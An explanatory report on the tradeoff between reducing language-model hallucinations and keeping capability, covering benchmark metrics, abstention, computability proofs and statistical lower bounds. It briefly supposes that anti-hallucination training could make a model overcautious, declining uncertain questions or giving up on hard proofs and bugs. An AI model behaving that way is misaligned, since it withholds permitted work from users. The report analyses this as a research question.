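# Can language models hallucinate less without losing capability? Architecture, training objectives and the evidence

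## What the tradeoff is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is correct, but some is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the rest. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

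Developers usually reduce hallucinations by training or instructing a model to abstain (reply "I don't know") when it is unsure. Abstention prevents errors, but it also withholds some answers that would have been right. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable. Some attribute it to limits on any computer program, or on anything that learns from a finite amount of text. Others attribute it to the way companies train and grade their models, which the companies could change.

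In a small test in May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the first author of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Each chatbot gave a plausible but wrong title and year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. DeepSeek gave a thesis on algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. Kalai's dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", which he finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. The researchers also asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

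### Errors about the world and errors about a text

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Two of the paper's invented examples show how much the meaning has broadened. In one, a model is given a news article reporting that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, but its summary states that the company exceeded them. In the other, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model, which has no text to consult and relies only on its training, names Haruki Murakami instead of the actual winner, Jon Fosse.

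Many papers call a contradiction of the supplied text "intrinsic" and other unsupported statements "extrinsic", though they draw the line in different places. Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can also depend on whether it is judged against the supplied text or against real-world facts. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher who studies summaries might count that as a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering might not.

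*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. A model whose training data end in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. From here on, this report uses "hallucination" in the broader sense, which includes the Tokyo answer.

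The dispute over tradeoffs is mainly about errors in what models say about the world. If a model contradicts a text it was given, a reader or a second program can find the error by checking the text. But a model answering from memory has no such text to check against, and if it doesn't know the fact, it can only guess or abstain.

### How training produces a model that guesses

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. No step in this process checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

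In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge body of text well. The text isn't labeled as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company article that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, contrasts spelling, which follows patterns a model can learn, with a pet's birthday, which follows none. *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of a legal brief. Lawyers cite real precedents in their briefs and don't write that they don't know the case law, so an invented citation resembles the training text more closely than an admission of ignorance does.

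Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, including examples of declining to answer if they want that behaviour.

They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring rule matters a great deal because giving no credit for "I don't know" makes guessing a better choice than admitting uncertainty.

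### Four measures and two models

A comparison in OpenAI's article shows how much depends on the choice of measure. It uses SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, describes an automatic grader that sorts each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper reports two disagreements with the grader in a manual check of 300 verdicts.

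OpenAI compared two of its smaller reasoning models from 2025, o4-mini and the later GPT-5-thinking-mini, both without web access. Newer models have replaced both, but the arithmetic is still useful. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | How to compute it | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | | 75% | 26% |
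| Abstained | | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Attempted accuracy | correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 24% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | % correct − % wrong | −51 | −4 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first by two percentage points, but the model is far behind on every other measure. When o4-mini lacked the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, and a user who relied on its answers would have been misled three times in four. Even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the accuracy ranking. GPT-5-thinking-mini gives 2 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than o4-mini, but 49 fewer wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04.

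Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A model can reach perfect attempted accuracy by answering one easy question and skipping the rest. The SimpleQA paper suggests combining accuracy and attempted accuracy in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which is about 24 for o4-mini and 30 for GPT-5-thinking-mini. But an extra guess raises the F-score on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so GPT-5-thinking-mini would raise its expected score by guessing whenever that chance is above 15%.

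Net score fixes this by subtracting a full point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. However, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who built the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark around net score, acknowledge that a model abstaining from every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested.

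The hallucination rate in the table follows that benchmark's formula, which also counts partly correct answers in the denominator. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps this formula. The rate is easy to misread because it excludes every question the model answered correctly. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 9 wrong and abstains once has a hallucination rate of 90%. A weak model with 10 right, 18 wrong and 72 abstentions has a rate of 20%, although it gives twice as many wrong answers. This is why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current list.

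OpenAI uses the same phrase for two other quantities. In its article, the phrase means wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 75% and 26% for the two models above. The GPT-5 system card, the technical report released with the model, also uses it for the share of individual factual claims that contain an error. By that measure, the larger model, GPT-5-thinking, had a rate 65% lower than that of its predecessor, o3, on typical ChatGPT conversations with web browsing. On SimpleQA without the web, its share of wrong answers was 40% against o3's 46%, a reduction of only 13%. Both reductions may well be correct, but a headline about "fewer hallucinations" could be based on either.

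All of these measures also leave out hedged answers, such as a half-remembered date offered as a guess. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that an honestly hedged error should not count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues admit that their split into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete, but defend it as better than a split without "I don't know".

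### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

A hypothetical model that answers 100 questions can illustrate the tradeoff. It is confident about 50 of its answers, and 46 of those are right. It is half sure about another 20, and 10 are right. The other 30 are blind guesses, and 3 are right. Its developers can choose how confident the model must be before it answers.

| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
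|---|---|---|---|---|
| every question | 59 | 41 | 0 | 18 |
| all but the blind guesses | 56 | 14 | 30 | 42 |
| only when confident | 46 | 4 | 50 | 42 |

These rows are points on one tradeoff curve, the set of accuracy and error levels that a single model can reach by answering more or less readily. Going from the top row to the bottom removes 37 errors and 13 correct answers, without the model learning anything new. The lower two rows tie on net score because the half-sure answers add ten right and ten wrong, so which row is better depends on how much harm an error does.

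Training can also move the whole curve, in two ways. First, the model's confidence can come to track its correctness more closely, even if it learns no new facts. Suppose the confident group now holds 55 right answers and 3 wrong ones. The model still gets 59 right when it must answer everything, but when it answers only where it is confident, it gives 9 more correct answers than before and one fewer error. Second, the model can learn new facts without its confidence getting better at picking out errors. If it learns ten facts that it used to guess wrongly, it gets 69 right when it answers everything, and 56 right and 4 wrong when it answers only where it is confident. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from added knowledge, and that models' ability to tell what they know from what they don't has improved much less.

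Real releases show both patterns, but less cleanly, because successive models differ in many ways at once. The results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 look like movement along a curve. On factual questions, the model abstains less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and ends with nearly the same net score. The change from o3 to GPT-5-thinking looks slightly more like a shift of the curve. On SimpleQA, o3 answered almost every question and got 54% right and 46% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking abstained on about 5% and got 55% right. Abstaining more could not have raised the share of questions o3 got right, but a difference of one percentage point is too small to support a firm conclusion.

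The comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini is harder to classify. If o4-mini had skipped 52 of every 100 questions at random, it would have kept about 12 of its 24 correct answers, but it would have kept all 24 if it had skipped only questions it was going to get wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly. Either it abstained mostly on questions it would have missed, or it knew more than o4-mini to begin with, and OpenAI's three percentages are not enough to tell which.

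### What fewer hallucinations might cost

Lost correct answers are the cost that the tables capture. Yona and colleagues call it the "utility tax".

Reducing hallucination may also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. A model that only repeats sentences from reliable text will make few errors but will be of little use for anything new. Theorists call how much of the range of valid outputs a model can produce its breadth, and some of their proofs show a tradeoff between breadth and avoiding errors.

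Training against hallucination might also weaken reasoning or coding. It changes the same weights that the model's other skills depend on, and Bang and colleagues note that post-training can make a model lose abilities it had already acquired, an effect known as the alignment tax. A model that has learned to decline uncertain questions might also become too cautious and give up on hard proofs or difficult bugs. A test of factual recall would not reveal either problem, so developers have to test reasoning and coding separately, before and after the training.

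The remaining tradeoff is that reducing hallucinations can take more computation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D, but its output was much longer. Searching the web also takes time and money. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues report what each model costs to run alongside its scores.

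Hallucination may also limit capability. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this argument with the example of building a moon rocket, which takes long chains of thought with very few errors. If each step of a task is right 99% of the time and no one catches the mistakes, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Raising reliability to 99.9% per step raises the success rate to about 90%, so a more reliable model is more capable at such work. Abstention alone does not provide this gain, because a model that stops at "I don't know" has not finished the task either. The model needs some way to act on its doubt, such as looking up the fact or checking the step.

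### What "built in" can mean

The claim that hallucination is built in to language models can mean at least five things, and what could be done about hallucination depends on which is meant. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, so hallucination is not strictly unavoidable. The serious versions of the claim are about systems that also have to be useful.

The broadest version holds that there are some questions no computer program can answer correctly, whatever its design or training. That leaves open whether such questions have much to do with the ones people ask chatbots.

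Another version applies to any learner with finite data. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no learning method can recover it, and a system that answers anyway must guess. Developers cannot remove this limit, but they can add data so that it affects fewer questions, or let the model search or abstain instead of guessing.

A narrower claim is that hallucinations come from the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. A design can cause errors, and Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot reliably predict whether "completely out of" is followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the word that decides it, "She" or "He", is too far back. It must fail on at least half of such cases, and a design that uses the whole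 sentence removes the problem. If transformers had an error of this sort, replacing or extending the design would fix it, though at considerable expense. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of pretraining does not depend on transformers, though they allow that a particular design can add errors of its own.

Hallucination might instead come from the next-word objective. Kalai and colleagues point to a slightly broader cause, which is training a model to match the statistical distribution of text, whether or not it does so one word at a time. They argue that errors follow naturally from this aim, but that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. Developers could choose another objective, but they would give up a lot, because models get most of their knowledge from pretraining. Post-training already departs from this objective to some extent.

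That leaves current post-training and grading, the easiest of the five to change. A company can reward abstention in its own reinforcement learning at any time. Public benchmarks are harder to change because many separate groups run them, and a developer that rewards abstention when others don't may drop in the rankings.

Several of these claims could be true together. Finite data may explain why a model lacks a fact, the pretraining objective may explain why it produces a plausible substitute, and grading may explain why later training does not eliminate this behavior.

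## The view that no language model can avoid hallucination

Some researchers argue that no training method, data set or design could remove hallucination, because it follows from the limits of computation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" because every model errs on infinitely many inputs. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination instead of trying to eliminate it.

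The central theorem behind these statements is sound and has a short proof, but people dispute whether it has much to do with the errors chatbots make in practice.

### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known proof. It avoids defining truth in the real world by working in a "formal world", where a function called the ground truth gives exactly one correct output for every input. A language model is also a function from inputs to outputs, and both functions must be computable, meaning that a program can work out the output for any input in a finite number of steps. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from the ground truth on at least one input. This definition is much broader than the usual one, since any mismatch counts, including an arithmetic error.

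The proof adapts Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century argument that some infinite sets are larger than others. It applies to any collection of models that a program can list one by one. The proof arranges them in a table with a row for each model at each stage of its training and a column for each possible question, in a fixed order. Training a model on more data therefore only moves it to another row. In this small invented example, the answers are numbers.

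| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Truth A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Truth B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Truth A adds one to each answer on the diagonal. Model 0 answers 4 to question 0, so the correct answer is 5. Model 1 answers 0 to question 1, so the correct answer is 1. However long the list is, every model in it gets the question with its own number wrong. A program can apply this rule, so truth A is computable, as the definition requires.

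One error per model might seem negligible, so Xu and colleagues also use a construction like truth B, where the correct answer to question n is the smallest number that none of models 0 to n gives. On question 2, models 0, 1 and 2 answer 1, 5 and 5, so the correct answer is 0. Model 2 happens to be right about question 0, but it is wrong about question 2 and every question after it. Every other model is also wrong from the question with its own number onward, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

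The training stages of a single model also form a list, so for any computable model there is a ground truth on which it hallucinates. Having the model check its own work doesn't avoid this, because a model combined with its checking procedure is also a computable model.

The proof, however, fixes the list of models first and then constructs a ground truth that contradicts them. Since that ground truth is computable, some program outside the list gets every answer right. Xu and colleagues also prove that for any listable collection of computable ground truths, there is a model that can learn each one perfectly from a finite number of examples. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version, in which every computable model hallucinates on the same ground truth, but no program can compute that ground truth.

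### The halting problem

Some natural questions, not just artificial truths built to contradict a list of models, are ones that no program can always answer correctly. The standard example is whether a given piece of code will eventually stop or run forever, which Alan Turing proved in 1936. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) applies this to a chatbot that has to predict whether Python programs will finish, and concludes that the chatbot must fail on infinitely many of them.

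In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) try to extend the result to everything a model does. They argue that every stage, from collecting training data to checking the finished text, carries some chance of "structural hallucination". For text generation, they reason that a model cannot determine in advance where its output will stop, so it cannot determine what it will write and could write anything, including falsehoods.

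The conclusion doesn't follow. A pocket calculator can't predict its result before computing it either, but it gets sums right. Developers also cap the length of a model's output, so generation always stops. The argument about finding facts has a similar gap. Banerjee and colleagues imagine a data set that grows without limit and argue that no general procedure can decide beforehand whether an arbitrary program will pick out the right item. But a particular search of a finite database can still succeed every time.

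Banerjee and colleagues base their argument about training data on a sentence in which a model states that some true facts are missing from its training database. If the sentence is false, the model has stated a falsehood. If it is true, nothing in the database can verify it, and they count unverifiable output as hallucination. They therefore classify a true sentence as a hallucination, which few users would accept. They are right that training data are always incomplete, but a model that lacks a fact doesn't have to invent one. They also accept that better models may hallucinate less often.

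### Conflicts among a model's components

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, asks how a model combines knowledge that is spread across its parts. The paper treats answering as an auction in which the parts bid to influence the answer and receive credits or charges for their contributions. Karpowicz wants four properties:

- Truthful reporting: no component gains by misrepresenting the knowledge it holds.
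- Conservation: the credits and charges add up to zero, so the answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied.
- Participation: every component with relevant knowledge does at least as well by contributing as by staying out.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that these cannot all hold when the components contest a fact, which roughly means that they all contain it and compete to assert it. If the first, third and fourth hold, conservation fails. The proof relies on a theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont from the economics of auctions. To make the components report truthfully, the auction must credit each one for how its report changes the outcome. Side payments can bring the total back to zero only if those credits split into separate parts for each component.

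A simplified case shows when side payments can balance and when they can't. Suppose two components contribute to an answer, and the answer's value is the number of relevant facts in it. If each component holds a different fact, the value is 1 when either reports alone and 2 when both report. The joint effect, beyond what each adds separately, is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the payments can balance. If both hold the same fact, the value is 1 whether one or both report. The joint effect is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which belongs to neither component alone, so no side payment can cancel it.

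Karpowicz finds similar imbalances when components produce probabilities, and in a simplified transformer. The size of the transformer's imbalance depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts, even though the division doesn't affect the model's output.

Even where the theorem applies, it establishes that an answer is overconfident, not that it is false, as Karpowicz says. A correct answer can also violate conservation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how trade talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It could invent a 15% tariff cut or refuse to answer. It could also give the information it has and state that the outcome is unknown, which would be truthful and leave nothing out. Karpowicz objects that users may find this last answer irritating and that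 training and human preferences favor complete stories, but these are incentives that developers can change.

### An open-ended world

Bowen Xu's *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) starts from the problem of induction, which it illustrates with a turkey that is fed at the same time every day. The turkey expects this to continue, but one day the farmer kills it. A language model also has finite experience and has to deal with cases unlike any it has encountered.

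Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of error. In false memorization, the model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct it. In false generalization, the model extends a pattern to a new case where it doesn't hold. Xu considers false generalization inevitable, because no amount of past data guarantees that a pattern will continue. Training a second model to catch the errors doesn't solve the problem, since the second model will also encounter unfamiliar cases.

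The argument is a good reason to doubt any guarantee of perfect accuracy. It is much less useful for estimating how many errors to expect, because a pattern that might fail can still hold almost all the time.

### How often the errors occur

The diagonal argument doesn't give an error rate either. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions even if users rarely see an error. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the tenth makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a thousand questions.

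Building on this point, Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, even when no program can compute the ground truth. The training data must contain enough questions from the same distribution as users' questions, each with an acceptable answer. To know in advance how many are enough, developers also need some information about how long users' questions tend to be.

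The proof uses a deliberately crude program that memorizes every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, unseen questions become rare, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Twenty-six letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about the truth. With too little data, any method has an expected error rate of at least one half for some possible set of correct answers.

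Real language is full of patterns, so real models need far less data than the memorizer, though the theorem doesn't establish how much less. It shows that uncomputability doesn't imply frequent errors, but not that developers can reach a low error rate with the data they have.

A program that stores the answers to a fixed test such as SimpleQA would get every question right, so computability doesn't limit the score. Computability also doesn't explain why chatbots invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since a program could produce the right one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities.

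Xu and colleagues' own experiments, from December 2023 to May 2024, contain errors of this kind. They asked five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, for the fifth character of strings of various lengths. Their theory implies that a model can learn this task perfectly, yet all five failed once the strings reached 256 characters. The models also failed to list every seven-letter string made only of a's and b's. Xu and colleagues present this failure as support for their theory, because the list doubles with each added letter and must eventually outgrow what such models can compute. But there are only 128 such strings, and a few lines of ordinary code can print them, so something other than the theoretical limit stopped the models.

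### Whether "I don't know" counts as an error

Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, a model hallucinates if it answers "I don't know" when the ground truth is anything else, so a model that always abstains hallucinates. When they discuss practical implications, however, they say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before answering one. There, they claim only that a model that answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world, which may differ from ours. For example, a model that has never seen the sum 14159 + 26535 and answers 40694 is right, even though a mathematician can define a world in which the answer is different.

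*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* is stricter. Its ground truth for the halting problem contains only "halts" and "doesn't halt", so a refusal counts against the model just as a wrong guess does.

Suzuki and colleagues allow a question to have several acceptable answers. For example, a model asked whether the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets) is true may reply that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every question, a one-line program that always gave that answer would never hallucinate, so their inevitability theorem has to rely on a ground truth that excludes it. Under such a ground truth, the memorizing program's blanks can count as hallucinations. In the ordinary sense of the word, a memorizing program with correct training data never hallucinates, because a blank is not a false statement.

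Bowen Xu agrees that "I don't know" isn't simply a wrong answer, and argues that saying so would prevent many supposedly inevitable errors. But a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, and it wouldn't if it declined every question outside its records. This is a fair objection to abstaining on every new question. A model can instead answer new questions when it has good grounds and abstain when it doesn't, although it will sometimes misjudge whether its grounds are good.

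### Every program, not only transformers

The computability proofs do not depend on any property of neural networks. Suzuki and colleagues define a language model as any computable function from text to text, which includes a spelling checker, a database query tool and every design that might replace the transformer. The proofs therefore give no reason to think that transformers hallucinate more than other systems, or that a new design would avoid hallucination.

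Xu and colleagues make an exception for models that consult outside sources such as databases. Their proof relies on choosing what counts as true after specifying the model, which no longer works if the model can look up the truth.

### Why a fixed list of questions is not enough

The best reply to these objections is that people don't use chatbots for a fixed list of questions. Xu and colleagues' conclusion is about models used as general problem solvers. People rephrase questions, combine them and ask about last week's news, so stored answers soon fail to cover what they ask. Developers also can't easily identify in advance which questions a model will answer without hallucinating, because a task that looks simple to a person may be hard to compute. Suzuki and colleagues' theorem requires users' questions to follow the distribution of the training data, and Bowen Xu argues that they will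 not keep doing so in a changing world.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations*, describes a related group of theorems known as the Consistent Reasoning Paradox. If each problem appears in only one form, some narrow system can answer all of them correctly, but a general system that tries to answer every formulation consistently will be wrong infinitely often on the same problems. For some problems, the general system also can't determine with more than 50% confidence whether its solution is correct.

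This reply refutes any promise of a general-purpose model that answers everything and never errs. It matters most where a single error could be disastrous, and Xu and colleagues advise against leaving safety-critical decisions to a model without outside checks. But the reply gives no error rate, and the paradox concerns a system that attempts every question.

### What remains of the tradeoff

Computability theory shows that no program can answer every possible question correctly, so a program that never errs must leave some questions unanswered. Whether this reduces its capability depends on what it could otherwise have done with those questions.

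Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But a checker that is allowed to abstain can avoid wrong answers. It runs a program for an hour and answers "stops" if the program stops, "runs forever" if it finds a proof of that, and "I don't know" otherwise. Its developers can make it more capable by giving it more time or better proof methods, and it will then answer more questions correctly while still never hallucinating.

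Factual questions are harder in one respect, because a model that is uncertain about a date can't settle it with a proof. If it abstains, it may withhold a correct answer. How often that happens depends on what the model learned from its training data and how well it can identify its own guesses, and computability theory doesn't measure either.

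## The view that learning from limited text forces errors or loss of variety

Unlike computability theory, statistics can give an error rate for some kinds of fact. A model learns from a finite sample of text, and statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. Theorists have used such an estimate to derive a minimum hallucination rate for models that have only been pretrained. Others have asked whether a model that never errs can still produce the full range of valid text. Both groups prove that there is a tradeoff, but their proofs require the model to cover things that its training data do not settle.

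### Facts that follow no pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of an invented post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A language model in a phone keyboard works well if it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", because people do write such sentences. But if the same model writes a post like this from scratch, the post will almost certainly be false, because only a tiny fraction of the lunches it could describe actually happened. A model that predicts text well can therefore still be bad at generating true statements.

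Facts of this kind are arbitrary, meaning that knowing thousands of other lunches doesn't help anyone work out this one. Arithmetic is different because a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair before. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts and assumes ideal conditions for the model, in which the world doesn't change, every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and the documents are independent samples of the same kind of text.

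The theorem also refers to calibration. A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if it generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text. This is different from the calibration of a model's stated confidence. For example, if we average the real-text frequencies of all the statements that a calibrated model generates with a probability of one in a million each, the result is also one in a million.

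This requirement forces errors. Suppose 30% of future lunch posts will describe lunches absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to devote roughly 30% of its output, or more, to unseen lunches. It can't distinguish the real ones, so it spreads this output over a huge number of possibilities, nearly all of them false.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, for any learning method and with a probability of at least 99%,

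hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and the "share of facts seen once" is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. The last two terms are usually small. With a million documents, 7/√n is 0.7 percentage points, and for lunches the possible falsehoods vastly outnumber the facts. If half of all lunch posts described a lunch that appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it wrote about.

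This version of the bound also assumes that, given the training data, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. That assumption fails, for example, for statements about what people had for lunch if they eat the same thing every day, and a model that learns their habits may hallucinate less.

### What facts seen once reveal

The link between facts seen once and facts never seen comes from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set has ten mentions of birthdays: four of Albert Einstein's, four of Marie Curie's and one each for two private people. To estimate the chance that the next mention will be about someone new, one can remove a mention at random and check whether the same person appears in the other nine. The person is missing only if the removed mention was about one of the two private people, so the estimate is 2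 in 10, or 20%.

The 20% is a share of mentions. The share of people would be 50%, since two of the four people here appear only once. The 20% is an estimate of how often people who are not in the data will come up. A model may remember both private people's birthdays perfectly, but their presence in the data suggests that the data missed many more people like them.

Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower this share. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training data, so the model may see a repeated fact only once.

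### From judging text to generating it

In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend this result to prompts, abstentions and errors other than hallucinations. They argue that producing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text, so anything that makes the two hard to tell apart also causes errors in generation.

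They make this precise with a classification problem called "Is-It-Valid". Each plausible text belongs to either a set V of valid texts or a set E of errors. Half of the test examples come from the same distribution as the training text, which by assumption contains no errors. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. A classifier has to label each example as valid or not.

Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text valid if it would generate that text with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. This cutoff is the probability that each error would have if the model produced nothing but errors, all equally often. The theorem then states that

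generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does.

The proof treats texts above and below the cutoff separately. Above it, the classifier goes wrong only when it labels an error as valid. Errors fill half of the test in equal proportions, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model generates each error above the cutoff with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

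Below the cutoff, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it labels as errors. If these make up a share b of real text, they make up b/2 of the test and so contribute b to twice the misclassification rate. By the definition of δ, at least b − δ of the model's output must fall below the cutoff. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be valid text below the cutoff, because there are at most |V| such texts and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the cutoff, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. Adding the contributions from above and below the cutoff gives the theorem.

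The bound can be very tight, as an example with one birthday shows. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a certain person, real text always gives the person's birthday, and only dates count as answers. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. Half of the test consists of errors, so the classifier is wrong about the other half and its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date has a probability above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

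### Birthdays across a whole training set

For a large set of people, Kalai and colleagues assume that each correct birthday is random and unrelated to the others. The training examples are questions about birthdays, each followed by either the right date or "I don't know". The singleton rate is the share of training examples that give the only answer in the data for the person in question. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on N examples satisfies

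error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the singleton rate is 20%, there are a billion examples and δ is zero, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the model errs on at least 19% of birthday questions. This is the basis for the paper's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The rule works only with a lot of data. With a million examples, the correction for sample size is nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%. The rule also assumes that people ask about the same individuals, in the same proportions, as the training text does. A user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

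The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated learning method that comes close to this minimum. The method memorizes every date in the training data. For people whose dates are not in the data, it abstains as often as real text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is at most a tiny amount above the singleton rate, so the minimum for calibrated models cannot be much higher.

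This method also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers abstain, which depends on what the writers know. Someone writing an obituary knows when the person was born and states the date, so a model that imitates obituaries will also state a date, whether or not it has any information about the person.

### The assumption behind the bound

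The bound forces errors only when δ is small. Pretraining keeps δ small because the standard training objective rewards the model for giving high probability to real text. If a model puts too little probability on texts above the cutoff, it could lower its training loss by multiplying the probability of each of those texts by a number slightly above one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the loss changes as this multiplier moves away from one. A model that training has brought to a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ of about zero, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

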